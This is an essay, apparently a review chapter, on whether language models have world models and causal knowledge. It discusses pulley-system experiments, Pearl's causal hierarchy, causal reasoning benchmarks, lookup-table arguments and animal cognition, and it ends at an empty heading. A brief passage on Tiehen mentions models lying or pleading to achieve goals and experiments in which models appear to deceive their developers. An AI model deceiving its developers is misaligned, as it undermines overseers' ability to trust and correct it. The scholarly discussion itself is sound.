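A person can lift a 100-newton weight hanging from one movable pulley by pulling with 50 newtons, because two stretches of rope share the load. She has to pull two metres of rope to raise the weight one metre, so the mechanical advantage is 2. An extra pulley on the ceiling would let her pull downwards, but the mechanical advantage would still be 2. Counting the pulleys therefore often gives a fair estimate, but it is sometimes wrong.

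The four models, from 2023 and 2024, were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 that can also process images, and GPT-4o. They received each diagram as code instead of a picture. The code was in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, and specified the position of each rope and pulley. Robertson and Wolff took two systems at each mechanical advantage from 1 to 5 and made three versions of each by adding pulleys that only redirect the rope. They then varied the height of the ceiling, the size of the pulleys and the thickness of the rope, using three values for each, which gave 810 diagrams. They also added code for parts that were not connected to anything. Each model received every diagram five times, for about 4,050 trials, and could reason step by step.

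GPT-4o gave the right number in 26.1% of trials, and the other three models did so in 23.1% to 23.7%. Guessing evenly among the five values would be right 20% of the time. Robertson and Wolff report that all four results are significantly above chance, but their test treats the trials as independent. Because all 810 diagrams are variations on ten basic systems, the evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests.

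The wrong answers were more informative. Estimates tended to rise with the true mechanical advantage, most clearly in GPT-4o, where it accounted for 42% of the variation between diagrams. But the number of pulleys, a sensible cue, predicted the estimates better than anything else did. Once Robertson and Wolff had controlled for the number of pulleys and the other visible features, the estimates of three models no longer rose with the true mechanical advantage, and GPT-4o's rose only slightly. Stray parts, ceiling height and rope thickness did not affect the estimates, and pulley size had at most a weak effect.

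In a second study each prompt contained two systems, one that worked and one with the same parts in random positions, and the models had to say which had the greater mechanical advantage. They chose the working system in 80.7% of trials on average, with a mean F1 of 0.8. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's "left" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases where "left" is correct in which the model says so. Then

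F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the working system is on the left in 50 of 100 pairs, and a model answers "left" for 60 pairs, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.73. Perfect answers give an F1 of 1, and random guessing between two equally common answers gives about 0.5.

The explanations for the right answers were often wrong. GPT-4 justified one choice by saying that the system it chose had more pulleys, when both had three, and it didn't mention that the other was in pieces.

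For the third study, Robertson and Wolff drew systems that looked properly connected but in which pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. They tested the two models still available, 300 times each. Claude 3 Opus, which had scored 92% on the jumbled systems, chose the working system in 46.3% of trials, and GPT-4o did so in 55.3%, with an F1 of 0.46. GPT-4o's accuracy was just above chance by the usual statistical test. But when the same pair appeared with left and right swapped, success in one arrangement was not associated with success in the other, so Robertson and Wolff attributed the result to a statistical artefact.

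### Are these world models "mental"?

Robertson and Wolff (2025) also published a conference abstract, *LLMs have "mental" models*, which covers only the first two studies. They reported 84% accuracy on the jumbled systems, an average that excludes GPT-4o, and concluded that the findings challenge the idea that language models are "only" next-token predictors. They kept a similar title for the full paper, but there they say the results offer "mixed support", and in the subtitle they call the use of world models "brittle".

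Two shortcuts would produce these results: counting the pulleys and checking whether the coordinates in the code join up. The second would detect a jumbled system, but not a connected one that transmits no force. Robertson and Wolff attribute much of the models' earlier success to "coarse heuristics or shallow cues". The models failed in the third study, the only one that required them to follow the force from the hand to the weight, as Hegarty's subjects did.

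Whether the title is right depends on which of Hegarty's two senses of "mental model" it uses. In the loose sense, a pulley-counting rule can be part of a mental model, so the title is true but rules out very little. In the strict sense, the experiments give no good evidence for it. As with GPT-4's sphere and cube, the failures don't prove that the structure was missing, since TikZ may have been the obstacle. The newest of the four models dates from November 2024, so we can't apply the scores to 2026 systems, which are far better at reading code.

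### People count pulleys too

Robertson and Wolff didn't test people on the same material, but Hegarty, Just and Morrison (1987) tested them on similar problems in *Individual Differences In Mechanical Ability*. They showed 43 students drawings of paired pulley systems and asked which system in each pair needed more force. Five students thought aloud, and four of them used the rule that more pulleys mean less effort. Of the 38 who took the test in a group, 25 got fewer than 59% of the problems right. About half of these low scorers thought the height of the system mattered, and 44% thought the size of the pulleys did.

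The language models did better than the weaker students on these irrelevant features. But seven of the thirteen high scorers, apparently unlike the language models, answered as if they were counting the ropes that bear the load. Counting those ropes always gave the right answer when only the mechanical advantage differed. *Comprehension Processes in Mechanical Reasoning* (Carpenter and Just, 1989) describes a progression from rules about visible parts, at the low end of ability, to rules about how the parts are arranged. By that measure the four language models were somewhere in the lower half. The scores aren't comparable, because the students looked at drawings and chose among three answers.

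A coarse model can also be the best one to have. Yildirim and Paul draw on a 2022 theory of maze planning by Mark Ho and colleagues, who tested it by having people plan routes and asking how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth representing according to the theory. Counting pulleys is a similar simplification, and it works as long as nobody adds pulleys that only redirect the rope.

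Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, directly compared people with language models, which the pulley study did not do. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with a missing word. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People chose the intended answer 71% of the time. Both people and models did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. Irrelevant details made a large difference. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so when it was stew.

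When a second group of 70 people saw some of the questions again later, those who had got a question wrong the first time tended to get it wrong again, so these mistakes weren't lapses of attention. But some of the answers may not be mistakes about physics. A reader who learns that there is stew and that Ali turned on the stove may reasonably assume that Ali is heating the stew, since otherwise there was little point in mentioning the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous. Even so, a system that answered only from the stated positions of objects would not treat coffee and stew so differently.

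They then looked inside the language models for the source of the resemblance. For each scenario, they wrote some variants that changed a relation that matters, such as north to south, and others that changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a painting to a mountain. They copied activations from one version into another to identify which attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens, responded mainly to relations and which to details, and they found both kinds. When they switched off the heads most sensitive to details, the answers of Gemma 4 12B, the model that had matched people best, became much less like people's. Switching off the heads sensitive to relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern held when they pooled results from 15 models.

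Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on matching patterns in everyday causal reasoning. They have evidence from activation edits for the language models, but their only evidence for people is that the answers are similar, and two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. The resemblance was also weaker in the strongest models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average, by avoiding mistakes that people often made. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models have simply learned better patterns, but they couldn't inspect the models.

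### Which people are the standard?

A language model's failure on a reworded problem is weaker evidence that it lacks a world model than critics often claim. They assume that a person with a world model would not be misled by the wording, but rewording misleads people too. If the coffee and the stew were a fair test, nearly all of the participants would fail it, and nobody would conclude that they have no idea how stoves work. Either such failures are compatible with having a world model, or people often answer without using the one they have.

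The same argument doesn't show that language models have whatever people have. Psychologists have reasons other than test scores, such as the order in which people look at the pulleys, to think that people sometimes use mental simulation. Someone who says that the soup will get warmer can also usually see the mistake when asked where the soup is. The pulley study would be more informative if people had judged the same pairs of systems as drawings, including the pairs with connected systems that transmit no force. If most people also chose at random in those pairs, the third study would no longer show a difference between language models and people. If people found those pairs easy, that would suggest that those language models lacked a way of following a force through a chain of parts.

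## Can knowledge of causes be learned from text?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's work contains a more exact counterpart to Goddu, Noë and Thompson's claim that prediction alone can't yield causal knowledge. Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. An associational question is about what we can infer from an observation, such as how likely a patient with a certain symptom is to have a disease. An interventional question is about what will happen if somebody acts, such as whether a patient's headache will go away if she takes an aspirin. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if things had gone differently. For example, if the patient took the aspirin and her headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin?

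Pearl's notation keeps observing and acting apart:

P(y | x) is the probability of y given that we observe x;

P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y given that somebody sets x from outside.

The watcher in Goddu and colleagues' traffic-light example learns probabilities of the form P(y | x) but nothing about P(y | do(x)). In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl argues that observation alone cannot answer interventional questions. Experiments alone also cannot answer counterfactual questions about the past, because we can't see how patients who took a drug would have done without it.

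Suppose that in a trial, half of the patients who take aspirin for a headache recover within an hour, and so do half of those who don't take it. Aspirin might have no effect, or it might cure half of the patients and prolong the headaches of the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial would give the same results either way, but only in the second case would a patient who took aspirin and recovered have recovered because of it.

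### Praying for rain

The philosopher Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, illustrates the difference between association and intervention with a case from economic history. Three economists studied church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. They found that a day was 71% more likely to be rainy if the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. They don't think the prayers caused the rain. Long dry spells in Murcia drive people to pray, and those dry spells also tend to end in rain.

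Records of prayer and rain alone can't show whether prayer causes rain, because different causal models can produce the same records. In an invented example, people pray in half of all months, and it rains in 60% of those months and 20% of the others. In model A, the rates differ because prayer causes rain. In model B, prayer does nothing, but people pray in exactly the months that follow a drought, and rain is more likely in those months.

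| | Model A: prayer causes rain | Model B: drought causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Prayer and rain | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Prayer, no rain | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rain, no prayer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rain if a bishop orders prayers every month | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rain if he forbids them | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Someone who only reads the records of prayer and rain sees the same four numbers under both models. The models disagree once the bishop steps in. In model B his order does not change how often there is a drought, so the chance of rain is

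0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4,

whether he orders prayers or forbids them.

More centuries of records would only give better estimates of the same four numbers. Those numbers are consistent with any chance of rain under an order to pray from 0.3 to 0.8. In 30% of months, people prayed of their own accord and it rained. An order would presumably have changed nothing in those months, so the chance is at least 0.3. In another 20%, they prayed of their own accord and it stayed dry, so the chance is at most 0.8.

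Recording the droughts wouldn't help in model B, because prayer and drought always go together. If people had sometimes prayed without a drought, a historian could compare months with and without prayer that followed the same weather. But she would have to assume that nothing else, such as the season, affected both prayer and rain, and she couldn't get that causal assumption from the records.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

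The prayer example is typical. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove that, for almost every possible causal system, even complete data from one of Pearl's levels leave some facts at the higher levels open. They call this the causal hierarchy theorem. It describes a case of underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses. More computing power or more data of the same kind would not settle the open facts. "Almost every" is meant in the technical sense that exceptions exist, but a system picked at random has zero probability of being one.

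*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that, without further assumptions, observational data never determine all the interventional facts. Experimental data sometimes determine the counterfactual facts, for instance in a system with no randomness.

An association can even suggest the opposite of a drug's true effect. In an example constructed by Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, who all have a natural resistance to the disease it treats. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of the rest, so the drug appears to save lives. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one.

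The theorem applies to someone who has only lower-level data. A researcher who already knows part of the causal structure can often work out the effect of an action from observations, as Bareinboim and colleagues explain. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright sums up the need for this prior knowledge as "no causes in, no causes out".

### Tiehen's argument

Tiehen uses Pearl's framework to argue that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. The argument has four premises:

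1. Language models learn only from associational data, namely how likely a piece of text is to continue in one way or another.
2. Associational data always leave open which causal claims are true.
3. A system can therefore reach causal conclusions only if it starts with causal assumptions that it did not learn from its data.
4. Standard language models start with no such assumptions.

Tiehen stands by this argument but is more interested in its consequences. He assumes that people understand each other using a theory about what beliefs and desires cause. A system with no grasp of causation can't have such a theory, so it can't intend to change anybody's beliefs. If a church set up a chatbot to type "Please God, make it rain" whenever a user mentioned a drought, the chatbot would not, on this view, be praying.

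Language models do well on psychologists' tests of understanding other minds, which seems to count against Tiehen's view. He replies that a child has to infer that someone is in pain, because mental states are hidden, whereas a language model can learn which words tend to appear near "pain" directly from text. He also thinks that a model with a real grasp of minds would constantly use it to achieve its goals, for example by lying or pleading, and he finds the evidence that models do this underwhelming. He grants, however, that experiments in which models appear to deceive their developers deserve more study.

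The theorem supports the premise about what associational data cannot determine. The premise about unlearned assumptions is too strong, because a system that runs experiments gets interventional data directly. It needs to assume little more than that no hidden factor controls both its actions and their results. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether language models learn only from associational data.

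### What kind of data is text?

In one sense, language models only observe. While a network learns to predict text, it receives a fixed record of which words follow which and can't change the record to see what happens. But the theorem limits what observing some variables can reveal about interventions on those same variables, and here the observed variables are words, while the causal question is about prayer and rain.

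Suppose the Murcia archive also contains the diary of a sceptical bishop. For many years he tossed a coin each month to decide whether to order prayers, and he noted that it rained in about four months out of ten whether or not he ordered them. Someone who reads the diary observes only words, but she learns the result of an intervention on prayer, which is enough to reject model A. Scientific articles, repair manuals and programmers' discussions of bugs contain many such reports, as well as explicit statements that one thing causes another.

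Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make the same point against Pearl in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They write that the data in a scientific paper do not become observational just because we read the paper instead of writing it. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) also accept that text is special in this way, although their *Causal Parrots* is a leading sceptical paper. They call this a "loop hole" in the theorem and show formally that observational data about one system can answer interventional questions about another, as the diary does for the weather in Murcia.

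A network that learns causes this way depends on what people chose to write. A chronicler may record the prayers that seemed to work and forget the rest, and for one sceptical bishop there may be a hundred priests who wrote that prayer brings rain. Zečević and colleagues point out that a system that takes its causal claims from text will take in false ones too. A reader already needs some causal knowledge to see why the bishop's coin is better evidence than the priests' testimony. Text contains explanations of this, but a network doesn't necessarily learn to apply them.

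Later training weakens Tiehen's premise further. Bareinboim and colleagues give reinforcement learning as their example of machine learning at the interventional level. Language models that learn to repair software by trial and reward, or that work as agents, therefore get interventional data about software, but not about droughts.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system could learn how to discover causes only from records of someone else's experiments. They trained a small network to imitate an expert program in a game with five variables, A to E. In each round, the expert set every variable in turn to see which others changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

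The causal links changed from round to round, but in the training rounds D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then had the network play on its own in rounds where E depended most strongly on D. It ran the experiments, used the unfamiliar link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices fitted the expert's strategy better than they did simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had given the highest value.

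Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, was also tested on a game that rewards the player for picking the odd object out. The object must be odd in the respect that counts, which may be colour, shape or texture, and the player can first alter objects to find out which it is. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three respects counted. Chinchilla could still play correctly when the third counted, provided that the examples included explanations and reasoning.

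Explanations can also help a network choose between causes that fit its observations equally well. In another experiment with small networks, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the networks could not tell from the rewards alone which feature mattered. Networks that had also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that had learned explanations about texture chose by texture. Language in the training data supplied the causal assumption that Pearl requires. If the explanations had been wrong, the networks would presumably have learned the wrong cause.

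These results are consistent with the theorem. The expert's records contained interventions, and the small network had to run its own experiments when Lampinen and colleagues tested it. It had passively learned a method for finding causes. The causal systems were tiny, and the researchers had selected Chinchilla's examples for how well they worked on similar tasks, so Chinchilla learned some of what it needed from the prompt. But the results refute the claim that a system trained on a fixed record can only repeat the causal links in that record.

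### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues draw a more sceptical conclusion from the loophole. A person can learn that air gets colder with altitude by measuring the temperature at many altitudes and working out the relation, or by reading about it on Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues suggest that only learning from the measurements amounts to understanding. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. They call such models "causal parrots".

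By that standard, people are parrots about most of what they know. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer have never analysed the data. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) defends language models on the grounds that people pass on parts of their world models through language, and that a learner can have a model without having built it herself. This defence works only if the learner takes in more than the wording. A pupil can work out that a balloonist's water might freeze if she has understood the Wikipedia article, but perhaps not if she has only memorised it.

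Zečević and colleagues' own tests fit the conjecture poorly. They gave language models chains such as "A causes B" and "B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% of 20 questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. Those scores are hard to interpret, because always answering yes would have scored 75%, and some of the questions may have been in GPT-4's training data. But GPT-4 also got all six questions right when the chains were about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, while GPT-3 got none right. Ordinary text does not state what a Quab causes, so GPT-4 probably applied a general rule about causal chains to the premises in the prompt. This is a very simple inference, but it goes beyond reciting text.

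### Tests of causal reasoning

Early tests often covered causes that people had already written about. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues studied what language models know about real causal relations. They were optimistic and proposed that analysts use the models as a source of background assumptions. But a model can answer such questions from memory. Corr2Cause, also from 2023, used abstract variables instead of familiar facts. Models of the time did little better than chance at judging whether a particular causal claim followed from the correlations among those variables.

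CLadder, a third test from 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. A program chooses a causal structure and some probabilities, turns them into a short passage with a yes-or-no question, and calculates the answer. Early models scored slightly above chance, while current reasoning models regularly score above 90%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined what these scores mean.

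They found that many CLadder questions can be answered with a shortcut. A typical question gives the rate of an outcome with and without a treatment, and asks whether imposing the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two rates nearly always gives the right answer in CLadder, but would give the wrong answer about Bareinboim and colleagues' drug. A simple statistical classifier trained on superficial features of the questions reached 87%.

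Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background conditions and the causal structure lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. When some or all of the probabilities needed for the answer were missing, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". On CounterBench, a newer test with similarly phrased questions, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is no better than guessing.

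Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. If a question states that 90% of patients recover without a treatment and omits the figure with it, a sensible reader will guess that the treatment doesn't help and beat chance without having memorised anything about CLadder. The CounterBench scores are also puzzling. The simple classifier had seen only CLadder but scored 79% on CounterBench, so the leading models can't have been using the same shortcuts. The results with the causal structure deleted are harder to explain away. If a model scores almost as well without the structure, a high score on CLadder is poor evidence that the model reasons from causes.

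*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that depends much less on recall. A language model manages a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The model can run 15 experiments on about 25 controls, and must then recommend a fix and explain the fault. The controls have realistic names, but Chen and colleagues assigned their causal roles at random, so knowledge from books doesn't reliably indicate what each control does. A model passes if its fix achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its causal explanation scores at least 80%.

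GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with publicly available parameters passed in less than 4%. In some cases the correlations pointed the wrong way, as with the drug, so a model that followed them would have turned the right control in the wrong direction. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 56% of its attempts at these cases. When the fault had two independent causes, it found one in only 6% of attempts. These last two percentages are rough, because there were only six cases of each kind and GPT-6 Astra attempted each case three times.

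The results are difficult to reconcile with Tiehen's conclusion that language models can't learn causal relations. A model couldn't pass just by trying controls and keeping whatever worked, which a defender of Tiehen could call trial and error. It also had to identify which signals were misleadingly correlated with the output, and whether each relevant control raised or lowered the output.

Chen and colleagues also asked the models yes-or-no questions about other hidden systems, and let them gather data on those systems before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% of these questions right in one set-up, although it almost never repaired a faulty system. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, got only 62%. Answering a causal question that someone else has posed is evidently a different skill from working out what to test.

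### Do words carry causal models?

Causal knowledge might also show in how a language model uses everyday words. According to one psychological theory, a person's concept of a mop includes a small causal model. The maker's purpose affects what the mop is made of, and the user's goal affects what he does with it. The material and the action then determine whether the floor gets dry.

In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, Musker and Pavlick (2024) gave three language models the stories that psychologists used in 2004 to test this theory on people. In one, Jane makes an object from thick cloth and a stick to wipe up spilled water, and John later uses it. Other versions change one element, for instance replacing the cloth with plastic bags. Musker and Pavlick asked the models whether John was likely to have wiped up the water, whether the story illustrated the function of a mop,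 and whether "mop" was the right word for the object.

If the theory is correct, Jane's purpose should matter little once the story specifies what the object is made of, because her purpose affects the floor only through the material. GPT-4's ratings followed this pattern and had a 0.92 correlation with people's ratings. GPT-3's results were mixed, and Falcon-40B did well in one experiment but failed a follow-up.

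Musker and Pavlick are reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 understands mops as people do. Psychologists had taken answers like GPT-4's to show that a person's concepts are grounded in the physical world. If a system that learned mainly from text gives the same answers, the test may not show such grounding in people either. The study also covered only mops, pencils and whistles.

### Stating causes, inferring them and acting on them

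A system can state causal facts if its training text contains them. Language models do this well, and so does an encyclopaedia. Pearl's hierarchy does not rule this out, because the text includes the results of experiments that other people have already done.

Inferring causes from data requires either interventions or causal assumptions, and a method for using them. A statistics program can infer causes from columns of numbers without representing what the numbers stand for. In ACED, the strongest language models of 2026 sometimes inferred causes in unfamiliar systems, but not reliably.

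A system achieves something further if it bases what it says, predicts and chooses on a single internal causal model. Some theorists have tried to prove that any agent that copes with enough changes in its surroundings must have such a model, but a high score on a list of questions does not show that a system has one.

Suppose a language model outputs the sentence "Prayer doesn't cause rain" and is then used to manage the water supply of a farm in Murcia. If it works from model B, it should raise its estimate of the chance of rain when the parish starts praying, since people there pray after droughts. But it should not change its estimate because of prayers that the farmer has paid for. If it has only learned to repeat the sentence about prayer, it may save water when the parish prays and waste water when the farmer pays for prayers.

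## Can right answers alone show that there is a model inside?

Suppose the language model on the farm in Murcia does well for years. It expects rain when the parish prays of its own accord and ignores the prayers that the farmer pays for. The farmer concludes that it contains a causal model of drought, prayer and rain. He has made an inference to the best explanation:

1. The system gives right answers in a wide range of cases.
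2. An inner model of the subject would explain this.
3. No rival explanation is as good.
4. So the system probably has an inner model.

Doctors and detectives often reason this way. But the conclusion can be wrong even if every premise is true, and it is unreliable if the farmer has overlooked a rival explanation. Some theorists have tried to replace the argument with a proof, which would make the search for rival explanations unnecessary.

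Wide success is harder to establish than it seems, because the test questions may have been in the model's training data. Millière and Buckner compare this to a student who finds the answer key on the internet. We can't tell from her marks how well she would do on other questions.

Success requires both an inner model and a suitable way of using it. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, so her success is evidence only about the part she uses. Another driver has a good map but reliably gets lost because he lines it up with his compass the wrong way round.

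Most of the disagreement, however, is about rival explanations.

### Tables of stored answers

The simplest alternative to an internal model is a lookup table, which pairs each input with a stored output, like the railway clerk's list of journeys. Li and colleagues use the example of noughts and crosses, which has only 5,478 positions that can arise in play. A table with a best move for each would fit on a phone, and a player who followed it would never lose.

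The philosopher Ned Block extended the idea to conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a large team that lists every exchange two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the stored exchanges that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine searches for exchanges that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. It can chat for an hour about anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since even a good pun would be one that a programmer had thought of.

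Block was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, so he needed just one imaginary counterexample. He claimed only that some inner processes, such as searching a list of ready-made replies, rule intelligence out. In his view, Martians who behaved like us but processed information quite differently would still be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his imaginary machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

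The farmer's argument can still hold despite Block's machine, because he claims only that an inner model is the best explanation of the right answers, not that they guarantee one. A rival explanation could weaken his argument only if it were a realistic account of the system on his farm.

### Why no table is big enough

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive

50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

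different prompts of 20 tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives this figure for the possible continuations of a text, but the arithmetic is the same. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and the models of a few years ago had at most about 10¹² parameters.

A table could leave out most of those prompts because they are gibberish. Block cites an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. Those 10¹⁵ sentences still amount to a thousand for every parameter, without counting sentences of other lengths. There could be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different hour-long conversations of 100 such sentences.

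Block replied that his machine needs only to be logically possible. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, asked instead what the laws of physics allow. His supplement, *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, assumes that speech carries about 17 bits of information per second. A table that covers t seconds of conversation then needs about

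2¹⁷ᵗ

entries, so each extra second makes it roughly 100,000 times larger. Shieber generously allows one bit of storage in every Planck volume, a region vastly smaller than an atom. But a bigger store also takes longer to search, because no signal travels faster than light. He calculates that the largest useful table would last for about 27 seconds of conversation. With a more realistic terabit per cubic centimetre, a store with a radius of one mile would last for less than six.

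Block's example still refutes the definition he was attacking, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. Shieber's result matters more to the farmer, who wants to know what an actual machine is doing.

The counting argument has a gap, though. A table needs to cover only the questions people ask, and many of those are the same. Neural networks can also memorise a great deal. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned the labels of millions of examples, even though researchers had assigned the labels at random and there was no rule to learn.

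Testers can close the gap between right answers and an internal model by making up new questions. Suppose a table holds answers to 10¹² of the 10¹⁵ sensible sentences, or one in a thousand. If a tester picks ten sentences at random, the chance that the table covers all ten is 10⁻³⁰. Real testers don't pick at random, but they can combine topics in ways that nobody has written about. Yetman also points to a version of the Othello network whose training data left out a quarter of the possible games. When researchers tested it on the full range of games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time.

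### Between a table and a model

If a system correctly answers far more questions than it could store answers to, it must be compressing what it learned. That rules out a lookup table but doesn't show that the system has a world model, because, as Yildirim and Paul note, there are many ways to compress the same data.

Yetman discusses a translation program that sorts English words by the pairs of letters they contain. It has learned that "cat" is *chat* and "kitten" is *chaton*. When it is first given "kitty", it correctly answers *chaton* because the word shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten". A table of whole words could not translate a word it didn't already contain. But the program would also translate "mitten" as *chaton*, since "mitten" shares four pairs of letters with "kitten".

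Some critics describe language models as doing approximate retrieval of this kind. Yetman replies that the program still represents features of its input, so approximate retrieval is not an alternative to representation. This seems right, but the program represents only features of spelling, and nothing about young cats. Yetman takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only text.

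Heuristics can also produce many right answers without a model. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a program that played a video game with a paddle, a ball and bricks. The program seems to have chosen its moves from pixel patterns specific to the original version of the game, without any concept of a paddle or a ball. One pattern can fit many screens, so the program didn't need a lookup table.

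*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that people who use Block's argument must stick to a complete table, not a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That rule is fair in a debate about Block's machine, but for language models, a set of tricks is a more serious alternative explanation of right answers than a complete table. Block himself suggested combining a smaller table with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines that picked out key words such as "father" and responded with stock phrases. Counting prompts doesn't rule out a much larger hybrid of this kind, learned from data. To decide between heuristics and a model, researchers need cases in which the two would give different answers.

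### The horse that could do sums

Animal psychologists have faced this problem for more than a century. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Asked for seven times two, he tapped fourteen times. *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) describes how investigators questioned Hans with and without a crowd, with and without blinkers, and with different people asking. Hans's success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. He was responding to small movements that people made unintentionally.

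Bayes' rule shows why his earlier successes had been such poor evidence. For any test result,

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | inner model) ÷ P(result | rival).

The odds compare an inner model with a particular rival explanation. Hans would tap fourteen times if he could do arithmetic, but also if he was reading cues from a questioner who knew the answer. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore about 1, and a thousand more right answers of this kind would hardly have changed the odds. If the questioner doesn't know the answer, the two probabilities are very different.

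A language model could score highly on ten thousand questions using either heuristics or a world model, if both would answer them correctly. Its answers to a few questions on which the two would disagree are better evidence of which it uses.

How likely each explanation was before the test also matters. In the 1890s the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it, a rule now called Morgan's canon. Psychologists have since used reflexes and simple conditioning as default explanations and looked for evidence against them. Millière and Buckner suggest treating Block's machine as the default for language models, and argue that the evidence refutes it.

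The canon is useful because it makes researchers spell out a rival explanation and test it, but it is less useful as a guide to what is probable. Although a lookup table is a "lower" process than a world model, a table too big to fit in the universe isn't a more likely explanation. After the table is ruled out, it is also unclear whether a compact model of balancing is simpler than several thousand separate rules about phrases.

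### Tolman's rats

In 1948 the American psychologist Edward Tolman described an experiment with rats that had learned a roundabout route to food. They crossed a round table, entered an alley and followed its turns to the end. The experimenters then blocked the alley and opened 18 new paths that radiated from the table. The most popular path, which 36% of the rats chose, ended close to where the food had been. If the rats had chosen at random, about 6% would have taken each path.

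Tolman inferred that the rats had learned a "cognitive map" of the area, not just a series of turns. His evidence was better than what Hans's audience had seen, because his experiment tested a rival explanation. A rat that had learned only the turns would have had no reason to prefer the path towards the food.

But the experiment left other rivals standing. There was a lamp near the food, so the rats may simply have headed for the light. In 1996 the biologist Andrew Bennett reviewed the evidence that animals take new short cuts and concluded that nobody had conclusively shown a cognitive map in any animal. He listed three simpler explanations that researchers had failed to exclude:

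- The short cut may not have been new to the animal.
- The animal may have kept a running total of how far it had gone and in which direction, which tells it the way back without a map of what lies between.
- It may have recognised a familiar landmark from a new angle and moved towards it.

Other evidence came from rats' brains. Li and colleagues cite the discovery of place cells and grid cells, neurons whose activity tracks where a rat is, as an example of a world model in the brain. The discovery makes it much more plausible that rats have something like a map, though it doesn't prove that Tolman's rats used one to choose a path.

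A short cut is therefore good evidence of a map only if the experimenter has controlled what the animal could have learned and seen. Experimenters can do this with rats by raising them in a laboratory and removing the lamp. A language model has learned from trillions of tokens, and outsiders usually can't find out which. A question that seems to require a new inference may be one that thousands of people have already answered in the training text.

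### Grzankowski's case against black-box testing

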